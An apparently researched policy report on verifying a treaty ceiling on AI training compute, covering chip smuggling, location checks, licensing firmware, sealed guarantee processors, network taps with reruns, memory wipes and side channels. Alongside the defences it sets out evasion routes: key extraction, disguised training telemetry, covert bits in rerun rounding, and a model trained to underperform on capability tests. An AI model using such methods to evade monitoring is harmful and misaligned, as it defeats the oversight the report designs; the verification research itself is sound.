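Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had also hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to end up in China. Tracking suspicious shipments can provide good evidence against a suspect, but it doesn't show whether shipments that seemed innocent were diverted. Inspectors could learn more by choosing shipments at random. If 3% of shipments were being diverted, trackers in 100 random ones would have a 95% chance of catching at least one diversion, and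 a larger sample would measure the diversion rate that Epoch AI had to guess. Smugglers who knew about the program would look for the trackers.

A single visit to a buyer is a weak safeguard against diversion. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order, so large that Nvidia had to send staff to confirm that the customer had installed the equipment. Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

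The legal cases have been slow. US officials put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public. The indictment covers $2.5 billion of servers but explicitly describes only $510 million worth reaching China, in April and May 2025. A plea deal in a smaller case, Hao Global, indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. As of April 2026, courts had not yet ruled on most of the allegations in Epoch AI's list. In September, C4ADS found that restricted chips were still reaching China.

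### What smuggling implies for a treaty

Chip tracking under a treaty should work better than the export controls have. Under those controls, nobody had to keep a register of chips after their first sale, and customs officers in several countries had little reason to look for them. With a register and repeated inspections, someone would have noticed Megaspeed's missing chips much sooner.

In other ways, the smuggling cases were easier to detect than a covert state project would be. Reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, so resellers advertise, and Epoch AI's researchers think about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these resellers. A government that wanted chips for a secret project could take them from its own companies or have its intelligence service buy them, so journalists would have no advertised seller to contact.

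Past smuggling would also make the first declarations unreliable. The buyers of smuggled chips have reasons to keep quiet, so the Chinese government may not know who all of them are. Even an honest declaration could omit hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, and a verifier who found some would not know whether the government had hidden them. An amnesty at the start would give the owners a reason to come forward.

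### Chips that are already out there

Older chips are likely to have worse records. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, with a combined capacity of about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The A100 came out in 2020, but Epoch AI's Nvidia data start in 2022, so this count leaves out the earliest ones. By the end of 2024, Nvidia had also sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s.

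Companies stop using a chip to train their best models after about four years, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. But if the ceiling is a fixed number of FLOP, an A100 is still as useful for exceeding it as it was in 2020, and its owner may want to sell it.

Hidden chips eventually fail. If a cheat keeps 200,000 H100-equivalents out of the register and 5% fail each year, about 120,000 remain after ten years and 43,000 after thirty. Those 43,000 could still complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about nine months. Chips stored switched off would probably last longer. The original count therefore matters for decades, even if every later chip goes straight into a monitored building.

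Most proposals leave consumer graphics cards out of the count. These cards do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, but shops sell them to the public for playing video games. MIRI thinks most of them are not powerful enough to need monitoring for now, though governments will have to revise the definition of an AI chip as training methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether someone could use consumer cards to exceed a ceiling.

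Training a large model on gaming cards would probably be awkward, partly because they have less memory than data-center chips. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, has 24 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80. A cheat would need 54 of the cards to match the 1,280 gigabytes of sixteen H100s, and the connections between them would be much slower. But distributed training has already made slow connections less of an obstacle. A cheat could plausibly exceed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP with a warehouse of gaming cards, and a register of data-center chips would not include any of them.

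### A secret chip factory

An actor could avoid the register by making its own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible today, because a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret. They don't give a minimum size, but the factory would be large even though a cheat would need few wafers. A standard silicon wafer, 300 millimeters across, has room for about 60 processors the size of the one in an H100. The 1,600 chips that could reach 10^24 FLOP in a week would fit on 27 wafers, and 100,000 chips would fit on about 1,700. Even if half the processors were defective, a large commercial plant could process enough wafers for either number of chips in a few days.

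Making AI chips in a secret factory is difficult because making 27 good wafers takes nearly the same machines, chemicals and expertise as making thousands. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, so the actor must either build a second secret factory or divert memory from one of the few companies that make it.

Huawei's experience suggests that producing AI chips at scale is hard even for a country that isn't trying to hide it. Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production, and the company supplements Chinese memory with stockpiled foreign memory, slower substitutes and smuggled parts. Even so, Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

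The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia supplied two thirds of the increase, even 1% of its output that year was about 90,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in just over four months. A secret factory would presumably make far fewer chips than Huawei's suppliers do, but a cheat aiming for 10^24 FLOP would also need far fewer than a 10^27 FLOP run requires.

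Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret chip factories to become feasible as a violation requires less compute. They think such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied, so the search for hidden data centers would fail first. They also suggest tracking chipmaking equipment, which would be especially useful under a permanent ceiling because a state could collect machines over many years. A list of EUV machines would not be enough, because export controls keep those out of China and Huawei's suppliers make AI chips with older types of machines.

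## Location checks and limits built into the chips

Counting chips would be easier if each one could show where it was, or stopped working once nobody could account for it. Engineers have proposed several hardware-enabled mechanisms for this, which are functions built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it). These mechanisms all depend on secret keys inside hardware that the suspected cheat owns and can take apart.

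### Timing a signed reply

The simplest mechanism estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a message. Advanced AI chips contain a private key, a secret number they use to sign data. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark records how long this took. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

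200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away.

Each landmark defines such a circle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that the chip must be where the circles overlap.

A signed reply to a random number is much harder to fake than a label. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the Supermicro defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with non-working copies of servers that carried the right labels and serial numbers. Those copies could not have produced a signed reply because they did not work.

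The distance estimate is imprecise. According to *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), the last stretch of an internet connection adds about 5 milliseconds, so a chip next door to the landmark might appear up to 500 km away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

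A cheat can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the cheat needs a faster route than the verifier expects. If the verifier allows for the detours that ordinary internet traffic takes, a direct private line could be fast enough. Radio signals also travel about 50% faster than light in fiber. To get a limit that holds for any route, the verifier must therefore assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, and a 10-millisecond round trip then shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

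Knowing roughly where a chip is may be good enough for export controls, which mostly depend on which country the chip is in. Under a capability ceiling, the verifier needs to know whether the chip is in the declared data center or in a warehouse across town. A landmark inside the declared building could help, because a round trip of one microsecond corresponds to a distance of only 100 meters. But the verifier would also have to know the chip's own processing time to almost the nearest microsecond.

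Chips in a crate or on a shelf cannot reply to a location challenge, and honest owners' chips also stop replying when they break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which had to replace about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner with 5 million chips would replace 22,500 a year, and inspectors would still have to check that they were really broken. A chip that nobody registered never receives a challenge.

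The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A basic version has worked on H100s, and Reuters reported that Google tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centers.

### A chip that needs a license

Offline licensing makes a chip stop unless its owner keeps supplying it with permission to run. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a minimal design that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. A license is a small file with the ID of one chip, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, and the regulator signs it. When the chip starts up:

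1. It looks for a license that has its own ID, a higher number than any it has already used, and a valid signature.
2. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the license number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another license.

Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about a week. The chip does not need an internet connection, because its owner can request the licenses separately and load them by hand.

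If inspectors discover that chips are missing, the regulator can stop issuing licenses for them. This makes hidden chips less useful but does not show where they are. Licensing also does not show what a licensed chip is doing, because the meter counts cycles regardless of the task. A week of licenses for 100,000 H100s permits about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which the owner could use to serve customers or to train a model with sixty times the compute of the lowest proposed limit.

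An owner might also try to use the same license twice, so the chip needs a record that nobody can erase. It could keep this record in fuses, which it can blow but not repair. Petrie guesses that existing chips have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and used one per license, each license would have to last nearly four months for the chip to keep running for thirty years. Within the term of one license, 100,000 missing chips could almost finish a 10^27 FLOP run. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random request each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. This needs no fuses, but the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

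Owners could also save up licenses in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests giving new licenses only to owners who show, with reports signed by the chips, that they have used their old ones.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system called a flexHEG. A small extra computer, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything outside it and can read all the data and instructions passing in either direction. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory. The guarantee processor can sign statements about the chip's work and block work that breaks a set of rules.

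Large training runs use many chips, so the guarantee processors would exchange signed reports and combine them. Unlike location checks or licenses, they could then certify that a model took less than, say, 10^24 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or any technical details. They could also certify that nobody had ever trained a larger model on a particular set of devices.

The owner, a government or a group of states acting together could hold the power to update the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Regular updates would help maintain a permanent ceiling because the parties could lower the FLOP limit as researchers learned to get more capability from less compute. But someone would have to keep issuing updates for as long as the ceiling lasted. If the parties could no longer agree on an update,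 even compliant chips would stop working.

A flexHEG could also test a model during training and halt the run if the model became too capable. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might train the model to do badly on the tests, and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem.

Scher and Thiergart note that strong flexHEGs would make location checks unnecessary, because the verifier could trust the chips wherever they were. This applies only to chips that have a flexHEG, and only while its enclosure resists attack.

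### Stolen keys and opened chips

The damage from a stolen key depends on which key it is.

| Stolen key | What the thief could do | Possible defense |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's private key | Forge that chip's replies and usage reports | Erase the key if someone opens the chip |
| The regulator's license key | Issue unlimited licenses for any chip | Require several regulators to sign each license |
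| The manufacturer's firmware key | Install firmware without the restrictions on any chip of that type | Strict security at the manufacturer |

A cheat who has a chip's private key can defeat a location check by moving the chip elsewhere and leaving a small computer in the declared building to answer the challenges with the key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its current key storage to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. They suggest that an attacker might extract a key with a focused ion beam, which can cut into a chip, or a laser scanning microscope.

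Other physical attacks don't need the key. The owner of a licensed chip could interfere with the wires that feed the meter, or disable the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This difficulty gives some protection against smugglers but less against a state, and even less if the ceiling is low, because exceeding it takes fewer chips. If altering a chip took one technician a day, fifty technicians could alter the 1,600 chips needed for a one-week run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Altering 100,000 chips would take them five and a half years. A state could also practice on its own chips and report the ones it ruined as ordinary failures.

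If sensors in a flexHEG's enclosure detected an attempt to open it, they would erase the keys. They could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing fuses throughout it. If an attacker got past the sensors, the device could sign false reports, and every chip that underreported its work would lower the certified total for the whole training run. Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand attacks by governments but expect early versions may have to compromise on security.

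An enclosure that only shows whether someone has opened it is easier to build, and it may be enough if inspectors visit often. The IAEA already uses such enclosures for its surveillance cameras.

Tee and Happel suggest a way to identify a chip without the key. No two chips are exactly alike, so when many parts of a chip try to update the same counter at once, the order in which they succeed forms a kind of fingerprint. The verifier records fingerprints for many random inputs before the chip is sold, then later has the chip reproduce one of them. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better of two runs always identified it.

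Twenty-four chips are very few compared with the millions a verifier would have to tell apart, and Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether fingerprints stay stable as chips age or change temperature. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, so a cheat who made it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip 2,900 km without its reply arriving late.

### American legislation and Nvidia's software

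Congress is close to requiring some check on where exported AI chips end up. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott approved adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, he was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than 50 years.

The Chip Security Act may not lead to location checks by signal delay. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", but periodic audits of the buyer's site would count as one. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move things out of sight. Stronger mechanisms could come three years after that first deadline, because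 the department has two years to assess them and two more to require them. The act also allows, but does not require, the department to keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, which would be valuable to a future treaty.

That version covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would not verify what American companies do at home. It would not introduce offline licensing either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism, which would restrict where a chip works. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans a stricter bill next year that would require licenses to operate advanced chips.

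In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia is a member, but Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of the job, using server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. Nvidia announced it as an optional tool in December 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialize in AI) outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas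 Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of those in use.

China has objected to both the legislation and the technology. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the chip measures to the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's cybersecurity regulator had earlier questioned Nvidia about whether its chips had backdoors that would let the United States bypass their security, which Nvidia strongly denied. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (Nellis and Martina) links the questioning to American calls for location checks.

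### Whether rivals could trust the same chip

Petrie and colleagues think verification built into chips could work even among powers that distrust each other. Ordinary inspections of AI development could expose national secrets, and it would be extremely hard to find an outside body that all the major powers would trust with them. A sealed processor could replace that body if every party could examine the processor, so they want its design to be fully open and its supply chain monitored to everyone's satisfaction. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the guarantee processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties, such as the United States and China, can each make one.

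The opposing view is that rival powers will never trust each other's chips, and China's reaction to even a location check supports it. A state that imports chips may fear a hidden off switch, while the verifier may fear that the owner has altered them. The manufacturer's home government could also defeat the checks without an ion beam, by ordering the company to hand over keys or sign special firmware. Signed replies from Nvidia chips would therefore be weak evidence to China that the United States was complying.

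A state needs to confirm that the chips it receives match the published design. It could cut open a random sample. If a tenth of the chips had a hidden circuit, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96% of the time. But the examiners would have to recognize the circuit, and an H100 has about 80 billion transistors. A guarantee processor can be far simpler and so easier to check. The AI chip beside it would still be a rival's product, though, and the maker could have hidden an off switch in it.

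For now, the case for built-in checks is strongest when a government is supervising companies or foreign buyers. Using them between the United States and China would require joint oversight of chip production, which neither country has accepted. External instruments such as network taps avoid part of this problem because they can work even if the chip's own reports are false.

### Chips without these features

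A permanent ceiling would also have to cover the millions of chips that companies have already sold. Petrie thinks a firmware update could bring licensing to some of them within a year. Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary features, including protection against reinstalling older firmware. Scher and Thiergart think this protection is probably too weak, in which case licensing might have to wait for new chips.

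Someone also has to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. That could persuade a cloud company that wants more chips, but a state that has already hidden 50,000 chips would not install it.

The verifier could require owners to keep older chips in monitored buildings, or buy the chips and destroy them. It could also check that registered chips have not moved by using the return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose for export controls. An inspector picks a serial number at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby embassy or consulate. This works on chips of any age. If an owner had secretly moved 1% of its registered chips out of reach, 300 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would have to watch for replicas and swapped serial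 numbers, and they could not request a chip that was never registered.

Delay makes the problem larger. If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year and stronger mechanisms took four years to arrive, the stock of chips without them would be about 46 times as large as it is now. The new mechanisms' digital signatures would also have to withstand decades of progress in code-breaking. The better the mechanisms worked, the more useful an old chip without them would be to someone trying to cheat.

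## Forbidden work inside a declared data center

Even if a verifier knows where an actor's chips are, it still has to find out what they are computing. The chips in a declared data center might be answering customers' questions, as the owner reports, or they might be training a forbidden model for part of each night. Inspectors walking past the racks would see no difference. Functions built into the chips could report the work, but rivals may not trust each other's chips, so researchers have looked for ways to check the work from outside the chips.

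The leading design monitors what goes in and out of the machines. A model that serves customers receives and returns text. If the verifier has an unalterable record of this traffic and knows which model the owner claims to run, it can run that model on the same input and check whether the output matches.

### From network tap to rerun

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out this design for two rival states. It works as follows:

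1. Inspectors make sure that every data cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world passes through a network tap.
2. The tap calculates a hash of the traffic and sends only the hash to the verifier. A hash is a short string of digits that acts as a fingerprint. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data.
3. The prover stores the full data, with a list of which hashes belong to which jobs.
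4. Weeks or years later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
5. The prover feeds that data into a sealed facility inside the data center. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, then rerun the declared job.
6. If the outputs match and the job was within the rules, the facility releases little more than a confirmation.

The prover cannot invent an innocent record after learning which hashes the verifier has chosen, because the invented data would not match.

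Storing all of a data center's output is cheap compared with the data center itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) considers a data center with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. It assumes that each token travels in its own 200-byte package, which is wasteful but common. The output would be 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. Hard drives to hold a year of it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. Keeping old records would be especially useful under a permanent ceiling, because the verifier could examine them again with better software, and a cheat would have to guess what that software might detect.

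As Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, operators can add taps to any existing AI data center. But training a model is harder to monitor than running one for customers. A few hundred chips can run a model on their own, so the traffic leaving the group is modest. A large training run may use the whole data center, so the verifier must either treat the entire cluster as one group or tap the fast internal cables, probably by sampling the light in them at random times.

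Honest reruns can also fail to match exactly. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and a tiny difference can change which word a model picks. If the verifier tolerates such differences, the prover can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape this way. For 200,000 busy chips that comes to

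200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

which is enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest leak that would remain in traffic passing through the tap.

The remedy is to make the work exactly repeatable. The prover would record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has used such information to reproduce the rounding of a 4-billion-parameter model. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a much larger model's outputs repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

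### Protecting each side without a shared chip

The verifier's equipment handles the prover's most valuable secrets, and the prover has many opportunities to tamper with it. Cankaya advises against waiting for a chip that both sides trust, though such a chip could solve both problems. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Other researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in a way that is hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

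In Cankaya's design, each party trusts only its own electronics and uses optical splitters to watch the other's. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together so that light entering one comes out of both, and either party can examine it under a microscope. When the verifier's tap sends a hash, a splitter gives the prover a copy. The prover calculates the hash from its own data, so it would notice if the tap had sent anything else.

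The tap might still leak secrets through the exact timing of its signals. The prover therefore routes the signals through its own device, which forwards them at a regular pace. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this device has not altered any hashes.

The prover could also hide messages in the parts of network traffic that carry arbitrary numbers. The tap overwrites these numbers, but some of the replacements have to be random, and whoever chose them could use them as a code. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues have each party commit to a secret number before either reveals theirs. The tap then combines the two numbers, so neither party can control the result.

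The sealed facility would contain at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Every group would receive the same data, and nothing would leave the facility unless their results agreed. The prover would also see every outgoing message. This protects both parties only if the groups have different weaknesses, so they should share as little hardware and software as possible.

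Few states could build their own fast AI chips for the reruns. Cankaya suggests that each party do the reruns on ordinary AI chips and compare the outputs on a much simpler computer that it trusts. The AI chips receive the inputs but not the prover's claimed output, so a sabotaged chip could not copy it.

Harack and colleagues would put the reruns in a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and guard together. One such building could serve many sites, but the prover would have to send its secrets there in encrypted form. Cankaya's facilities would keep the secrets on the prover's own site, but the parties would have many more rooms to guard. Harack and colleagues consider two ways to make the fingerprints, network devices and the security features of existing AI chips, and suggest running both in parallel so that a flaw in one would not defeat the other. They think focused work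 could produce external devices in as little as several months, compared with several years for new functions on chips, though they acknowledge many open questions about using the devices at scale.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed facility. They let the prover demonstrate that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. They are still very slow. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens, which the same chip could do in well under a second without the proof. Because the verifier needs proofs only for a small sample, Cankaya thinks even this slowdown may become acceptable.

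### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction f of the records is false. A random check lands on a true record, and so misses the cheating, with probability 1 − f. The chance that n checks all miss it is (1 − f)^n, so the chance that at least one check finds a false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
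| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so a data center that produces a billion records a day needs no more checks than one that produces a million.

The lower the ceiling, the smaller the diversion a verifier has to catch. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a cheat would have to divert about a third of the chips to complete a 10^27 FLOP run within a year. If the share of false records equals the share of chips doing forbidden work, eight random checks would have a 95% chance of exposing the cheat. A 10^24 FLOP run would need only 100 chips, or 0.1% of the site, to finish in four months. Under the same assumption, the verifier would need about 3,000 checks over those four months, or roughly 26 a day, for the same chance of detection. That is practical if the checks are automated.

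If a rerun detects a false record only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many checks. The larger weakness is that forbidden work may not produce any false records, because a job that sends nothing through the cables leaves the verifier nothing to sample.

### Checking what is in memory

A covert job could run inside the monitored group for months, keeping its half-trained model in memory until someone found a way to get it out. The verifier can interrupt this by making the prover erase everything.

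The verifier first gives the machines a secret starting number, from which they calculate enough random-looking data to fill all their memory. It then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each reply. A machine that has kept something else in that space must recalculate the missing data or fetch it from elsewhere, and either takes too long. All the machines have to do this at the same time, or the prover could move a hidden model from one to another.

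Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports the hardware engineering firm's early tests on a Raspberry Pi (a small hobby computer) and Nvidia H200 hardware. From the H200 results, the firm estimates that filling the memory of one unit of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, or about 24 hours with the disks included. The firm's test disk was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes a second, but it averaged about 160 when filled completely. One answer is to keep disks out of the monitored group.

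Some memory always goes unerased, because the erasing program and its drivers need space to run. Amodo Design hopes to reduce the unerased memory to less than about one gigabyte. That may still be too much, because Clymer calculates in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that a one-gigabyte model would occupy only 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 modern chips.

Clymer also suggests accounting for the machines' time. While rerunning a sample of declared jobs, the verifier can measure how much computing and memory they need, then compare the total with what the chips can provide. Any large gap needs an explanation, though honest operators will have gaps too, since customers send fewer requests at night.

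### Power meters and chip telemetry

Power meters offer another check on unexplained work. For each token, training takes about three times as much computation as running a model, because the chips must also calculate how to correct the parameters. A meter on the rack's power supply can record the extra energy without relying on the chips' own reports. But meters are imprecise. If the verifier could account for a 100,000-chip site's power use only to within 2%, the unexplained power could run 2,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six days.

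Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether software could recognize training from readings that Nvidia chips already produce. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, but nothing about the AI model or its data. Their 1,404 runs covered nine chip models and included training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing. The software was 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a chip was training.

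They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the software in response. The software recognized 43% to 87% of the training under the hardest disguises when it had not seen that disguise before. In these tests, the evader had studied an earlier version of the software. The software did much better on disguised runs that used several chips, catching at least 99.6% of them. This is encouraging because any large run needs many chips, but the largest tests used eight chips, not thousands.

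False alarms would be a problem at large sites. The software wrongly labeled about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips doing other work would have about 3,000 wrongly flagged at any moment. The verifier can set a stricter threshold, which would miss more training, or use the alarms only to decide which records to rerun.

The results also assume that the readings are genuine. An owner who controls the machines could send false ones, so Rahman and Tajdari call for protected hardware to collect and sign the readings. Most proposed ceilings also allow some training, and recognizing that a workload is training does not show how large the run is.

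### Leaks around the taps

The taps are useful only if the chips have no other way to communicate. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the alternatives, including radio waves, sound in pipes or metal, signals on power cables and hidden optical fibers. In one experiment, ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits a second by radio through a concrete wall 15 centimeters thick.

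Information theory limits how much any such channel can carry:

C = B × log2(1 + S/N),

where C is the number of bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band, S is the strength of the signal and N is the strength of the noise. The verifier can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and add noise with jammers. To hold a radio band one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

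MIRI argues that the verifier can tolerate a few thousand bits a second. A model with 70 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, contains 560 billion bits. At 5,000 bits a second, copying it out would take about three and a half years.

That is a long time for a company in a race but not for a state trying to evade a permanent ceiling. A 7-billion-parameter model would take only about four months. The same channel could carry 54 megabytes a day, enough for many thousands of pages of text, so researchers could still get the results of a forbidden experiment. The sealed facility needs much stricter protection because Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter there.

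The materials would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking ten racks apart to look for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. These figures come from a three-week study, and MIRI expects that governments would want to build and attack a prototype before trusting the design.

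### Reinforcement learning and hidden chips

Limits on communication slow ordinary training because the chips have to exchange updates about as large as the model. Reinforcement learning may need much less communication. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference.

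Clymer therefore worried that an actor could divide the work, making the attempts on its declared chips and calculating the updates in a hidden data center with perhaps 5% as much computing power. The actor would still have to move new versions of the model into the declared data center and the best attempts out, but Clymer thought the prototypes of the time left enough slack for both.

The argument depends on the hidden site. If an actor owns 5 million H100-equivalents, a hidden site with 5% of them would have 250,000, enough to complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about a month and a half without the declared chips. Such a site would be a serious breach and hard to hide. Adding the declared chips would let the actor go much further beyond the ceiling, so failing to find the hidden chips also weakens the checks on the declared ones.

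Clymer thinks any one of three measures would probably make this impractical with current training methods:

- The verifier accounts for more than 95% of the declared chips' computing or memory.
- The prover wipes the memory every few minutes.
- Reruns leave less than 0.01% of the output traffic available for hidden messages.

The published results fall short of the last two requirements. A wipe takes 43 minutes, which is too long to repeat every few minutes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate 0.1 bits per token, which is about 0.5% of what a token can carry and fifty times Clymer's limit, although exactly repeatable outputs could bring it close to zero. Clymer later added that reruns and memory accounting were probably workable.

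Even then, Clymer expected communication limits to work for at least a year, not forever. Training may not always need more communication than inference, and AI that can invent new training methods might quickly remove the difference. So a permanent ceiling could not rely on communication limits alone.

### Telling a fault from a violation

A rerun can fail to match because the prover lied, the software had a bug, or a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. If the verifier accepts malfunction as an excuse, a cheater can use that excuse too. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, Cankaya expects the agreement to collapse under false accusations.

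Cankaya and colleagues estimate from the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run that a data center with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. They calculate that a prover could send only about 1,000 bits a day by faking some of these failures.

Faults make sampling less powerful than the formula implies. Suppose 0.1% of honest records fail the check, and a cheat falsifies another 0.1%. In 3,000 checks, the verifier expects three failures from an honest prover and six from the cheat. If it raises an alarm at six or more failures, it catches the cheat only 55% of the time and accuses an honest prover 8% of the time. In 30,000 checks, it expects 30 and 60 failures, and an alarm at 45 or more catches the cheat about 98% of the time and accuses an honest prover less than 1% of the time.

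The type of failure also helps distinguish cheating from error. In Cankaya's design, a prover that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the challenge outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different output, or if the computers in the sealed facility disagree, the parties investigate. The parties would have to test the system beforehand to learn its normal fault rate, and agree on steps that end in a clear finding of error or cheating. Cankaya leaves those steps open because they are partly a political question.

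### Prototypes by late 2026

Many of the parts for the device that Cankaya and colleagues proposed in April 2026 already exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and telephone companies use taps for lawful surveillance. But the proposed device itself was still a design. The team's software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. They thought a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

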